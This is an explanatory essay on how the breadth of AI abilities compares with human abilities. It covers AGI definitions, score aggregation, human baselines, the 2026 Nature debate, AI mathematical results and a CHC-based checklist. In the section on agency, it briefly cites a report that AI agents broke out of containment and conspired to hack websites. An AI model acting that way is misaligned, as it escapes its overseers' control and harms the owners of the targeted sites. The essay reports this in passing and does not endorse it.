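# How broad AI abilities are compared with human abilities: knowledge, physical action and communication

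## What breadth of ability means and how it is compared

Breadth of ability is the number of different kinds of task that a person or a machine can do at some stated level. Most comparisons of artificial intelligence (AI) with people look at how well a program does one kind of task, such as whether it beats a chess champion or reads an X-ray as accurately as a radiologist. Whether AI systems can do more or fewer kinds of task than people is a separate question, and researchers looking at the same systems give opposite answers. They disagree partly about facts, but a good deal of the disagreement comes from choices about what to count and whom to compare, which no test result can settle.

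### The systems

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text, and often on images and sound, until it can answer questions, write essays or produce working code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. What a model learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network. A company can load one set of weights onto many machines and run thousands of copies at once. Each copy holds its own conversation, but all of them start with the same knowledge.

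An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a few lines of code. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the result. The model reads the result and writes the next command, and the loop repeats until the model completes the task or gives up. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of the word, and even OpenAI and Anthropic stress different properties. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions. The oldest covers anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them, which would include a thermostat.

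A robot policy is the program that turns a robot's camera images and sensor readings into movements. Some policies, called vision-language-action models, build on a model that has already learned from images and text, so they can take instructions in words. A chatbot that explains how to fold a shirt is usually a separate program from a policy that folds one, and a good explanation from the chatbot is weak evidence that the policy can fold the shirt.

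### Breadth and proficiency

A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but it can do almost nothing else. An educated adult multiplies slowly and makes mistakes, but can also read a lease, cook dinner, calm a frightened child, find the way across an unfamiliar town and do thousands of other things, most of them only adequately. Proficiency is how well a system does a given kind of task. The calculator is highly proficient at multiplication but has hardly any breadth. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains the same contrast, with computers' vastly superhuman performance at some tasks as an example of what general intelligence is not.

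The number of tasks a system can do is easy to separate from how well it does them in the case of a calculator. This is harder in other cases, because counting the tasks requires first deciding how well they must be done. A language model covers nearly every subject with a written literature if it only has to produce something relevant. It can do fewer tasks if the result must be good enough for a professional to hand to a client, and how many fewer varies a lot from field to field. Researchers call such an uneven profile "jagged", meaning that a system is very good at some tasks and very bad at others that people find no harder.

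### Four choices behind a verdict

Comparing the breadth of AI and human abilities requires a list of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI with roughly human range and level of ability, and in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sorted its many definitions into four scopes: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, and the important things humans can do. The choice of scope can decide the result in advance. If the list contains only things humans can do, humanity as a whole gets full marks by definition, and a machine can at best match it. People do badly if the list includes everything. Goldfeder and colleagues give the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest human chess player, who plays far worse than a program that is not hard to write.

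Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, since a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of any of them. The reply seems right for comparing ranges of ability, because even a very simple programmable computer could compute anything computable with unlimited time and memory, so what is possible in principle doesn't distinguish a person from a machine.

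The comparison can also be restricted to mental tasks. In "Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argued that physical skill adds to a system's generality but is not a requirement for AGI. Steve Wozniak's "coffee test" does require physical skill, since a machine passes by making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

Being able to do a task is different from being able to learn it. Most adults cannot drive a forklift today but could after a short course, so they would fail a test of present ability and pass a test of learning. The difference is large for language models, because many current systems learn lasting things only during training. They can also use the text they are given, but they start a new conversation without it unless another program has stored it. Comparisons therefore tend to favor models when they count present abilities and people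 when they count abilities that could be learned.

Scores on many tasks also need combining, and the arithmetic can matter more than the scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, showed this with ten scores for GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, which came from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, where the standard is a well-educated adult. Fourati combined them with the generalised mean,

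$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where each $s_i$ is a score in one domain and $p$ controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At $p = 1$ this is the plain average, and GPT-5 gets 58%. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and GPT-5 gets 16%. At $p = -1$, the harmonic mean, it gets 0%. Fourati's own measure averages the results over the whole range from −1 to 1 and comes to 24%.

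The 16% is so low because GPT-5 scored 0% for storing new long-term memories, and any zero makes a geometric or harmonic mean zero. It is above zero only because Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth, so the figure depends on the size of that floor. Raising the memory score to 30% would add three points to the plain average but, by the same formula, lift the geometric mean to roughly 55%. Neither rule is simply correct, because a plain average lets great skill at algebra offset an inability to store memories, while geometric and harmonic means let one badly measured domain outweigh nine good ones. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines both the average and another measure, the level that a system reaches on all but a small stated share of tasks.

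A comparison must also specify whether it covers one copy of a model or all its copies, and one person or all people. A model could have more knowledge than any individual but less than all people combined. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, compares AGI with a single median person, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem using 2010 technology. It allows that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances running in parallel.

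Tools make it even less clear what is being tested. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in search engine or code runner, but admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. If a model can look up historical dates, a history quiz no longer measures its memory. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison get the same tools.

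### How definitions of AGI differ

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition covers paid work and leaves out anything nobody pays for. Taken literally, it includes plumbing and nursing, though Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. They also note that legal or social barriers might keep a system from doing a job it is able to do, and it is unclear whether that job would count under the charter. OpenAI's newer statement of principles puts less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

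Morris and colleagues proposed a grid that classifies AI systems by depth, which they call performance, and breadth, which they call generality. Depth has six levels. Level 0 is software without AI, such as a calculator. Level 1, "Emerging", means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. The higher levels are "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (at least the 90th), "Exceptional" (at least the 99th) and "Superhuman" (better than everyone). Breadth is either narrow or general. They rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, superhuman but narrow. They rated the ChatGPT of September 2023 general but only "Emerging", although it reached "Competent" at short essays and simple coding.

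The grid clearly separates the calculator from the educated adult, but it doesn't determine whether a system is broad enough to count as general, because Morris and colleagues left open which tasks make up the "general" column and what share of them a system must pass. They expected a very high share, but probably not all. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, raises the related worry that there is no settled procedure for later changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule).

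Kasirzadeh and Gabriel thought the split between narrow and general AI was too coarse, so they replaced it with degrees of generality. G.0 means no ability in any domain. A G.1 system masters one task but cannot transfer its skill even to closely related tasks. G.2 covers a family of related tasks, G.3 several domains that call for different cognitive abilities, G.4 the majority of human cognitive domains, and G.5 all of them. They rated the Go program AlphaGo G.1 and a Waymo self-driving car G.2. ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could operate a web browser, were both rated G.3. That tie shows a weakness in the scale, which has no method for counting domains and no fixed level of proficiency within them. Disputes about newer models mostly concern whether they have passed from "several domains" to "most" or "all".

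The table sets these definitions against the four choices, with ASI added as the most demanding case.

| Definition | Which tasks | Do or learn | How many | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter, AGI | Economically valuable work | Do | Most | "Humans", not specified further |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Cognitive tasks | Do, with learning new skills among the tasks | Most; exact share left open | The median adult who has the skill |
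| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, G.5 | Human cognitive tasks | Do | All | No level stated |
| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | All domains of human activity | Do | Virtually all | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts |

### Which humans

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Researchers choose different groups. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so its English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate adults, and its medical skill with that of the median doctor. Burnell and colleagues prefer a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, most of whom have never studied medicine. Genewein and colleagues describe their AGI as "median human-level" and equate it with "Competent AGI", though the two medians belong to very different groups. A system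 that matched the median practitioner in most cognitive skills would have a wider range than any single person, since nobody practises law, medicine, accountancy and structural engineering at once.

The most demanding standard compares an AI with the best person alive. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI* reported that Legg separates "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do, from "full AGI", which also covers feats such as composing symphonies or devising new scientific theories. Many looser definitions shift between the two. The online essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* points out that "anything a human can do" sounds like an ordinary standard but requires genius, because it includes what Einstein did.

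Scoring above the human median in every ability at once is harder than it sounds. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and treat a score above the human median in all ten as significant. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would achieve this. Human abilities are correlated to some extent, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair and normally distributed scores, only one person in eleven would. A system that falls short in one faculty has therefore failed a test that most people would also fail.

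The conditions under which people are tested matter about as much as which people are tested. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 153 people answer questions about images, using 960 items from ten published benchmarks. Every participant worked under four viewing conditions. In the hardest, an image appeared for 80 milliseconds before the question was shown. In the easiest, participants read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. With two answer options per item, accuracy among the online participants was 67% in the hardest condition and 81% in the easiest. Of 20 AI models tested on the same items, 13 beat the human score from the hardest condition and 6 beat the score from the easiest. Most of these models were small or old, so the counts are evidence of how the choice of human baseline affects the comparison, not of how well the best AI performs.

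The scores of people who took their time did not show the limit of human ability either. On V*, a benchmark that tests finding small details in large pictures, the published human score is 99%, but Kang and colleagues' participants scored 61%. They could not zoom in, and some of the targets may have been too small to make out on the screen.

Readers of a benchmark report can rarely check any of this. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduce image-question benchmarks and found that 52 had no human baseline. Another 28, more than half of those with a human score, didn't report how many people were tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, requires at least the number of participants and their qualifications, so these 28 papers would not meet it.

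## The view that AI is already generally intelligent

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. Neither defined AGI or named a test for it, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, so their claims are hard to evaluate. Researchers had made the same claim earlier and given arguments for it.

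In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that ChatGPT and its rivals were already generally intelligent. They admitted that these models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, but compared them to ENIAC, the American computer of 1945. ENIAC was far slower and less reliable than its successors, yet it still counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer because people could program it to do different things. Language models, they argued, were likewise general despite their flaws. The models covered any topic that people had written about online, did many kinds of tasks, handled images as well as text, and worked in dozens of languages. They could also take on a new task from a description or a few examples, which a chess program like IBM's Deep Blue could not do.

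The claim covered only tasks that people can do, that a user can describe in ordinary language, and whose results someone can measure. Within those limits, it fits the grid of Morris and colleagues, who rated the ChatGPT of the same year general but only "Emerging". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, placed the essay in a long line of premature announcements, going back to Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision would take one summer.

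### The argument in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, reached the same conclusion in a *Nature* comment in February 2026, with much better models to point to. The four authors work on philosophy, linguistics and machine learning at the University of California San Diego. They compare language models with an individual person, and only on cognitive tasks, since they think general intelligence doesn't require a body. Their argument runs roughly like this:

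1. People have general intelligence.
2. No person knows everything or can do every task, so general intelligence cannot require perfection or universal mastery. It also doesn't require a mind that works like a human one.
3. People infer general intelligence in each other from conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head.
4. Language models show more of this behaviour than anyone would demand of a single person.
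5. The best explanation is that language models have general intelligence too.

In an article for the University of California, Johnson describes three tiers of evidence for the claim about behaviour. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the level of the Turing test. The second, the expert tier, includes gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, the superhuman tier, consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues held that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that it would be unfair to require the third because hardly any human reaches it.

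Some people doubt that anyone, including humans, has general intelligence. Chen and colleagues mention this view but set it aside. Kenny Easwaran, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy site Daily Nous, was not sure they could invoke Alan Turing in doing so. Turing had a precise concept of universality for computing machines, but it's unclear that he would have applied it to intelligence. This matters less than it seems for comparing ranges of ability. If human intelligence is merely broad, the argument still leads to the interesting claim that language models' intelligence is about as broad.

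A bigger problem is that "more evidence" doesn't establish the conclusion. Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. A model that beats any one lawyer at physics and any one physicist at law has shown a very wide range of abilities, but that range could be larger than a human's and still leave out many things that almost every adult can do. Showing that the model meets the definition requires testing those things too, not just listing expert feats. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to a related slip, from "general intelligence" in the ordinary sense to "AGI", a term with its own history and several competing definitions.

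A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on another philosophy blog, Leiter Reports, thought the comparison was too favourable to AI. The commenter argued that AI systems have vast data, energy and memory, so comparing them with people on results alone is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. The analogy is good, but it doesn't quite support the complaint about resources, because the amount of energy a system uses has no bearing on how many kinds of task it can do. A cannonball falls short of a bird in the range of things it can do, since it cannot turn, land or take off again.

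### Whether behaviour is enough

The philosopher Tim Maudlin posted the same objection on both blogs. He described a table that gives a sensible next reply to every possible typed conversation. A machine that only looked up replies in this table could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent, so he concluded that good behaviour cannot be the definition of intelligence.

This seems right as a point about definitions. It is weaker against an argument to the best explanation, because the table cannot be how any real model works. A table covering every message of 200 characters, written with 30 symbols, would need about $30^{200}$ entries, or roughly $10^{295}$, while the visible universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. Maudlin accepts that the table is impossible to build but replies that its size doesn't matter. He argues that once an unintelligent system could in principle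 produce the behaviour, it is an open question how small such a system can be, and he thinks language models are the answer.

His other argument is better. He can usually tell at a glance whether something in a grocery shop is real fruit. But if he learned that many people had spent years making objects that look like fruit, it would be irrational to keep relying on a glance. In the same way, knowing that a speaker is a human without a phone is relevant evidence about what lies behind the words, and using it is not prejudice against machines.

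This also matters for breadth, whether or not the word "intelligent" applies. The look-up table would have an enormous range of abilities, so how a system works would not affect a count of what it can do if every ability had been tested. But no one has tested everything, so tests sample a few tasks and other abilities are inferred from the results. When a person passes a law exam, the examiners can infer a great deal about what else that person can do, because they know a lot about people. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conceded in 2023 that this inference fails for a model whose developers have tuned it to the exam. There is therefore good reason to accept weak evidence of a person's abilities, and asking for more evidence from a model is not a double standard.

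In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro defends behaviour as evidence of intelligence by examining how people dismiss it. When a being they presume to be unintelligent does something clever, people often accept that it did so but call it imitation. Gilestro finds this pattern in how people treat disfavoured groups of humans as well as machines. The warning has some force against Maudlin, who said on Daily Nous, when asked directly, that no output, however good, would persuade him by itself. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call criticism like Maudlin's prescriptive because it requires a system to be built a certain way as well as to pass the test.

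*Nature* later printed a short reply with an argument similar to Maudlin's. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues compare people and language models by their outputs, as if both were black boxes, when only the human mind is one. Engineers built the models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci argues that this already explains the models' behaviour without attributing intelligence to them, whereas no alternative to intelligence is available to explain human behaviour.

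The asymmetry is real, but Vannacci concludes too much from it. Knowing what engineers trained a network to do doesn't explain how the finished network does it, just as knowing that evolution favoured survival doesn't explain how anyone does algebra. Leon Bergen, one of the *Nature* authors, told Johnson that researchers have no detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Vannacci also asks for evidence that the known mechanism cannot fully account for the behaviour. No computer program could supply this, because its mechanism always accounts for everything it does. Vannacci accepts that AGI is possible in principle, but this test seems to rule it out for anything people design.

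### World models, agency, learning and errors

Critics often say that language models lack a "world model", an internal representation of how things are and how they work. Chen and colleagues reply that having one only means being able to say what would happen if circumstances were different. Other researchers define it differently. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) requires only that a network represent the current state of the world in some nontrivial way, and does not require it to simulate actions. *Beyond World Models* (2025) describes a stricter definition, under which the network must capture the causal processes behind its data and not just surface patterns.

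Ali Hasan pointed out on Daily Nous that the *Nature* reply doesn't discuss John Searle's Chinese room, the thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he doesn't understand. A definition based on correct predictions is still the useful one for measuring a range of abilities, as long as the questions are new. They need to be new because, as *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) explains, a model may follow "smoke" with "fire" because the two words so often occur together as effect and cause. People therefore can't tell from a correct answer about smoke whether the model knows how fires work or only how people write about them.

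The reply on agency is less convincing. Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents usually act only when a user starts them. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered accurately when asked and did nothing otherwise, and conclude that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. Will Conner, also on Daily Nous, said he would press a student for much more. It is at least plausible that a *generally* intelligent system has to carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals when a situation changes, and pursue them adaptively. The oracle example shows that something could be intelligent without doing this, but not that it could be generally intelligent.

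Conner's objection also applies under the paper's own definition. Noticing what needs doing and starting on it is a cognitive task that humans do all day, so a system that cannot do it has a gap in its abilities. The facts have changed somewhat since February. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that computer scientists once said it would be time to panic when agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and he writes that such prophecies have now come true. An agent that does this while completing an assigned task has chosen intermediate goals that nobody gave it, but this does not show whether it would find something worthwhile to do without an assignment.

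One objection is that children pick up a concept from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year. Elisa Freschi thinks this misjudges the scale of the difference, which in her view suggests that a baby recognises a pattern while a model merely accumulates data. The chess example shows that a slow learner can be just as good at chess, but not that learning speed is irrelevant to acquiring other skills. Someone who needs ten years for each game will learn fewer games in a lifetime, unless, like a language model, they can study thousands at once before anyone asks them to play.

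Proponents reply to the objection about false statements that people have false memories too, and often state them confidently. Another Daily Nous commenter noted that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their knowledge runs out, and would probably be right about where they make mistakes, whereas a model's errors are hard to predict. A 2025 study, described by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, gives some support for this difference. People and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions, and their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give firm ratings even if the input flagged the uncertainty.

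### Benchmarks

Quattrociocchi, Marcus and a co-author direct their main criticism at the evidence for the expert tier. AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and they accuse Chen and colleagues of replacing this with good test scores. Developers can train models on a test's questions or close imitations of them. In one medical study, the models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing but became unstable after small changes to the questions. A model that answers correctly without the information it should need has probably picked up patterns in how the questions are written.

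*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues more generally that existing benchmarks don't cover all the requirements of general intelligence, so rising scores cannot show that a system meets them. That is fair, but it shows only that the case for AI already being generally intelligent is incomplete. Quattrociocchi and colleagues try to show that the case is wrong, using economic evidence such as 2023 studies of how much of a typical job AI could do and an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. The job studies concern much weaker systems than those of 2026. The productivity figure depends on how many firms adopt AI and how they use it, as well as on what it can do.

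By the time Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote, language models had solved a few of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. The researchers replied that some of these problems were obscure rather than deep, and that the models had mostly searched and recombined known techniques, a judgment they took from Terence Tao. This was reasonable at the time. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, in January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt put the models' ability at about the level of a contest problem.

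### What the mathematical results of 2026 add

On May 20 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture on unit distances, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among a set of points in the plane. Quanta Magazine called the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model and noted that it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians improved on the result within weeks.

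On October 6 OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as solving problems for which nobody expects a fast method. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of his wife Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards that proof for years. She found a completely new construction in it, which she called "some alien craziness". The construction was unlike the codes that specialists had been using, so it is hard to describe as a recombination of known techniques.

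In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a stronger form of the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof takes up 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the P versus NP problem, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that on November 24 OpenAI settled both of the problems for which he had started Polymath projects, in which mathematicians collaborate openly online. Those projects began in 2010 and 2015, and neither found the answer.

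The comparison is now between a company's best unreleased models, running in an unknown number of copies, and everyone who ever tried the problem, rather than between one model and one person. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing time the result took or how much its researchers steered the work. Lists of successes also leave out the failures. When OpenAI presented ten earlier results in August, its researcher Noam Brown said that they had tried other major problems without success, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

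The results do show breadth within mathematics. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) sorts part of the October release by subject, with 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, 37 in combinatorics, and others in logic, quantum computing, probability and representation theory. One internal model produced all of them. No mathematician works at research level in all of these fields, so within mathematics the model has a wider range than any single person, as well as greater depth.

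These results show much less about ability outside mathematics, because the problems all have the same form. Somebody has already stated the question exactly, and a correct answer stays correct regardless of who reads it or when. Even mathematics involves more than solving such problems. Lauren Williams of Harvard told The Washington Post (2026) that people wrongly imagine mathematicians pulling a conjecture out of a box and trying to prove it. Moshkovitz wrote in her messages that the paper with the Unique Games proof was so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help, and that its citations were often irrelevant. A human author who could find such a proof could almost certainly explain it better.

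Whether a result is useful is a separate question. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a fairly short path of edges connects any two corners of any many-dimensional polyhedron. It bears on the speed of the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimization problems. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts considers the disproof remarkably strong but of limited practical relevance. The smallest counterexample it constructs has about $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions, and the versions of the simplex method used in practice use tricks the conjecture doesn't cover.

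GPT-6 Astra's scores suggest that a model can be nearly perfect at mathematics without being nearly perfect at office work. Wu (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on complex professional tasks and 41.4% on office workflows. These percentages have no common human baseline, so 41.4% is not necessarily worse than a person would do.

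This exposes a weakness in Chen and colleagues' three tiers, which mostly rank abilities by difficulty. In mathematics, AI reached the superhuman tier within ten months of their saying that nobody should require it. A person who proved the Riemann hypothesis could also be relied on to fill in a form or follow a change of plan. But a language model's success in the top tier is not good evidence that it has the abilities below, so those need testing one by one.

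## The view that AI is still narrower than an educated adult

Four months before the *Nature* comment, Hendrycks and colleagues tested ordinary abilities one by one and reached the opposite conclusion. They define AGI as an AI with at least the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They listed such an adult's mental abilities, assigned points to each, and scored two OpenAI models. GPT-4, from 2023, got 27 points out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, got 57. The researchers concluded that current AIs have a smaller range of abilities than educated people but greatly outperform them at certain tasks. They compared one system with one person and left out motor skills.

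### A checklist from intelligence testing

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, the leading account of how human mental abilities fit together. Researchers built it up over more than a century by giving people many different tests and using factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. If people who remember strings of digits well also tend to remember strings of words well, the two tests probably draw on a common ability. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with dozens of narrow ones at the bottom, a handful of broad ones such as visual processing above them, and general intelligence at the top. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give in person now follow this theory, at least implicitly.

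Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from this theory and gave each a weight of 10%. They adapted the human tests fairly loosely, writing a description and some sample questions for each narrow ability and often adding a pass mark on an existing exam or benchmark. For common sense, a system needs more than 85% on a benchmark about everyday physics, with internet search switched off. For writing, it needs 4 out of 6 on the essay section of the GRE, an American exam for graduate admissions. For science, a top mark in two subjects at the level of an introductory college course earns full points. One test of memory storage is to ask the system for an address that the user gave earlier in the day. Anyone can do the grading by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may reach different totals.

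| Area (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | 70% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | 40% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | 40% |
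| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | 60% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | 30% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | |

GPT-5 lost most of its points on tasks that an adult would hardly notice were a test. It scored zero for avoiding invented facts and for visual reasoning, such as working out which flat shape folds into a cube. It got full marks for transcribing speech but none for rhythm or for judging musical notes. It also scored zero on seven of the ten speed tests, including reaction time and moving a mouse pointer.

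Hendrycks and colleagues put the most stress on the score of zero for storing memories. Users work around this gap by pasting everything relevant into the conversation, and around invented facts by connecting the model to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they give a brittle illusion of breadth, since a very long conversation takes a lot of computation and cannot hold weeks of experience. This seems right for a job that depends on weeks of experience. But for a task that lasts an afternoon, a model with good notes can do what a person does from memory, so that task should count among those the model can do.

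It is unclear how far GPT-5's score of 57% is below an educated adult's, because an educated adult wouldn't score 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% stands for a highly proficient person who has mastered every area, which takes more than a degree. Many graduates would lose points where the test requires top marks in two sciences, two social sciences and two branches of history. The visual section also asks for short videos on request, which few people could make. The gap between GPT-5 and a typical graduate must therefore be smaller than 43 points, but nobody knows by how much.

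It is also out of date. No one appears to have published scores of this kind for a 2026 model, and in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. AI models have improved a lot since GPT-5. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-5 scores 150 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores about 162. But the index doesn't show which abilities improved. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics on the Hendrycks test, so further gains in mathematics would not raise its successor's total.

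### Ways of combining ten scores

GPT-5's ten percentages have a mean of 57 and a median of 50. The median would stay the same if the score for storing memories rose from 0 to 30. The minimum is 0, so the geometric mean (the tenth root of the scores' product) is also 0. Counting the areas that reach a pass mark comes closest to measuring breadth. GPT-5 passes three areas with a pass mark of 90%, five with 60% and eight with 40%.

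GPT-4 scored only 7% and GPT-5 24% on Fourati's measure, which averages the generalised mean over exponents $p$ from −1 to 1. (Fourati started from a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point above the present total.) The 24% depends heavily on the choice of range. For most negative values of $p$, a single score of zero brings the result almost to zero, so half the range contributes very little. Averaging the same formula from 0 to 1 would give GPT-5 roughly 45%.

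Fourati describes the floor of one millionth as a minimal detectable competence, but the Hendrycks test is too coarse to detect competence that small. It mostly awards whole points out of ten for each area, so a zero means only that the system failed to earn the first point. For the ten scores above, the geometric mean is about 15% with a floor of one millionth, 39% with a floor of 1% and 45% with a floor of 5%.

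Fourati argues for strictness because abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, and a complex system is often only as good as its weakest part. In support, he notes that GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. I would not put much weight on this comparison because the percentages measure different things.

 Newer models have since come close to full marks on ARC-AGI-2, and that alone says nothing about whether they can store memories.

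Whether a strength should make up for a weakness depends on what the tasks require. Suppose a task needs a score of at least 60% in every area it draws on. GPT-5 reaches that in five areas out of ten. If each task drew on one area, picked at random, GPT-5 could do half of them. If each drew on two, it could do 22% (10 of the 45 possible pairs), and if each drew on three, only 8%. Strength in mathematics doesn't make up for poor eyesight in a task that needs both. But real tasks don't combine areas at random. Many office tasks use only reading, writing, knowledge and reasoning, and for those the average score understates GPT-5's ability.

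The strictest rules also give wrong results for people. A deaf professor would presumably score 0 for auditory processing and so have a geometric mean of 0, but nobody would conclude that the professor lacks general intelligence. Results under strict rules also depend on how finely the list divides the mind, since everyone would score zero on something if the list were long enough. When Fourati applied a weighted geometric mean within the reasoning area, GPT-5's score there fell from 70% to 19% because the model had scored zero on one of the area's five abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total.

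### Comparing with real people

Burnell and colleagues object that existing tests of this kind lack solid comparisons with human performance. Their framework, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, also has ten parts but divides the mind differently. Eight faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these eight. General knowledge, a tenth of the Hendrycks total, is only one part of memory in this framework.

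Evaluators would give a system many tasks for each faculty, ideally unpublished ones that no developer could have trained on. The adults in the human baseline would do the same tasks, and the evaluators would calculate the percentage of those adults the system beats in each faculty. This avoids arbitrary pass marks, but a system that is right 95% of the time could rank near the bottom on a task that nearly every adult does perfectly.

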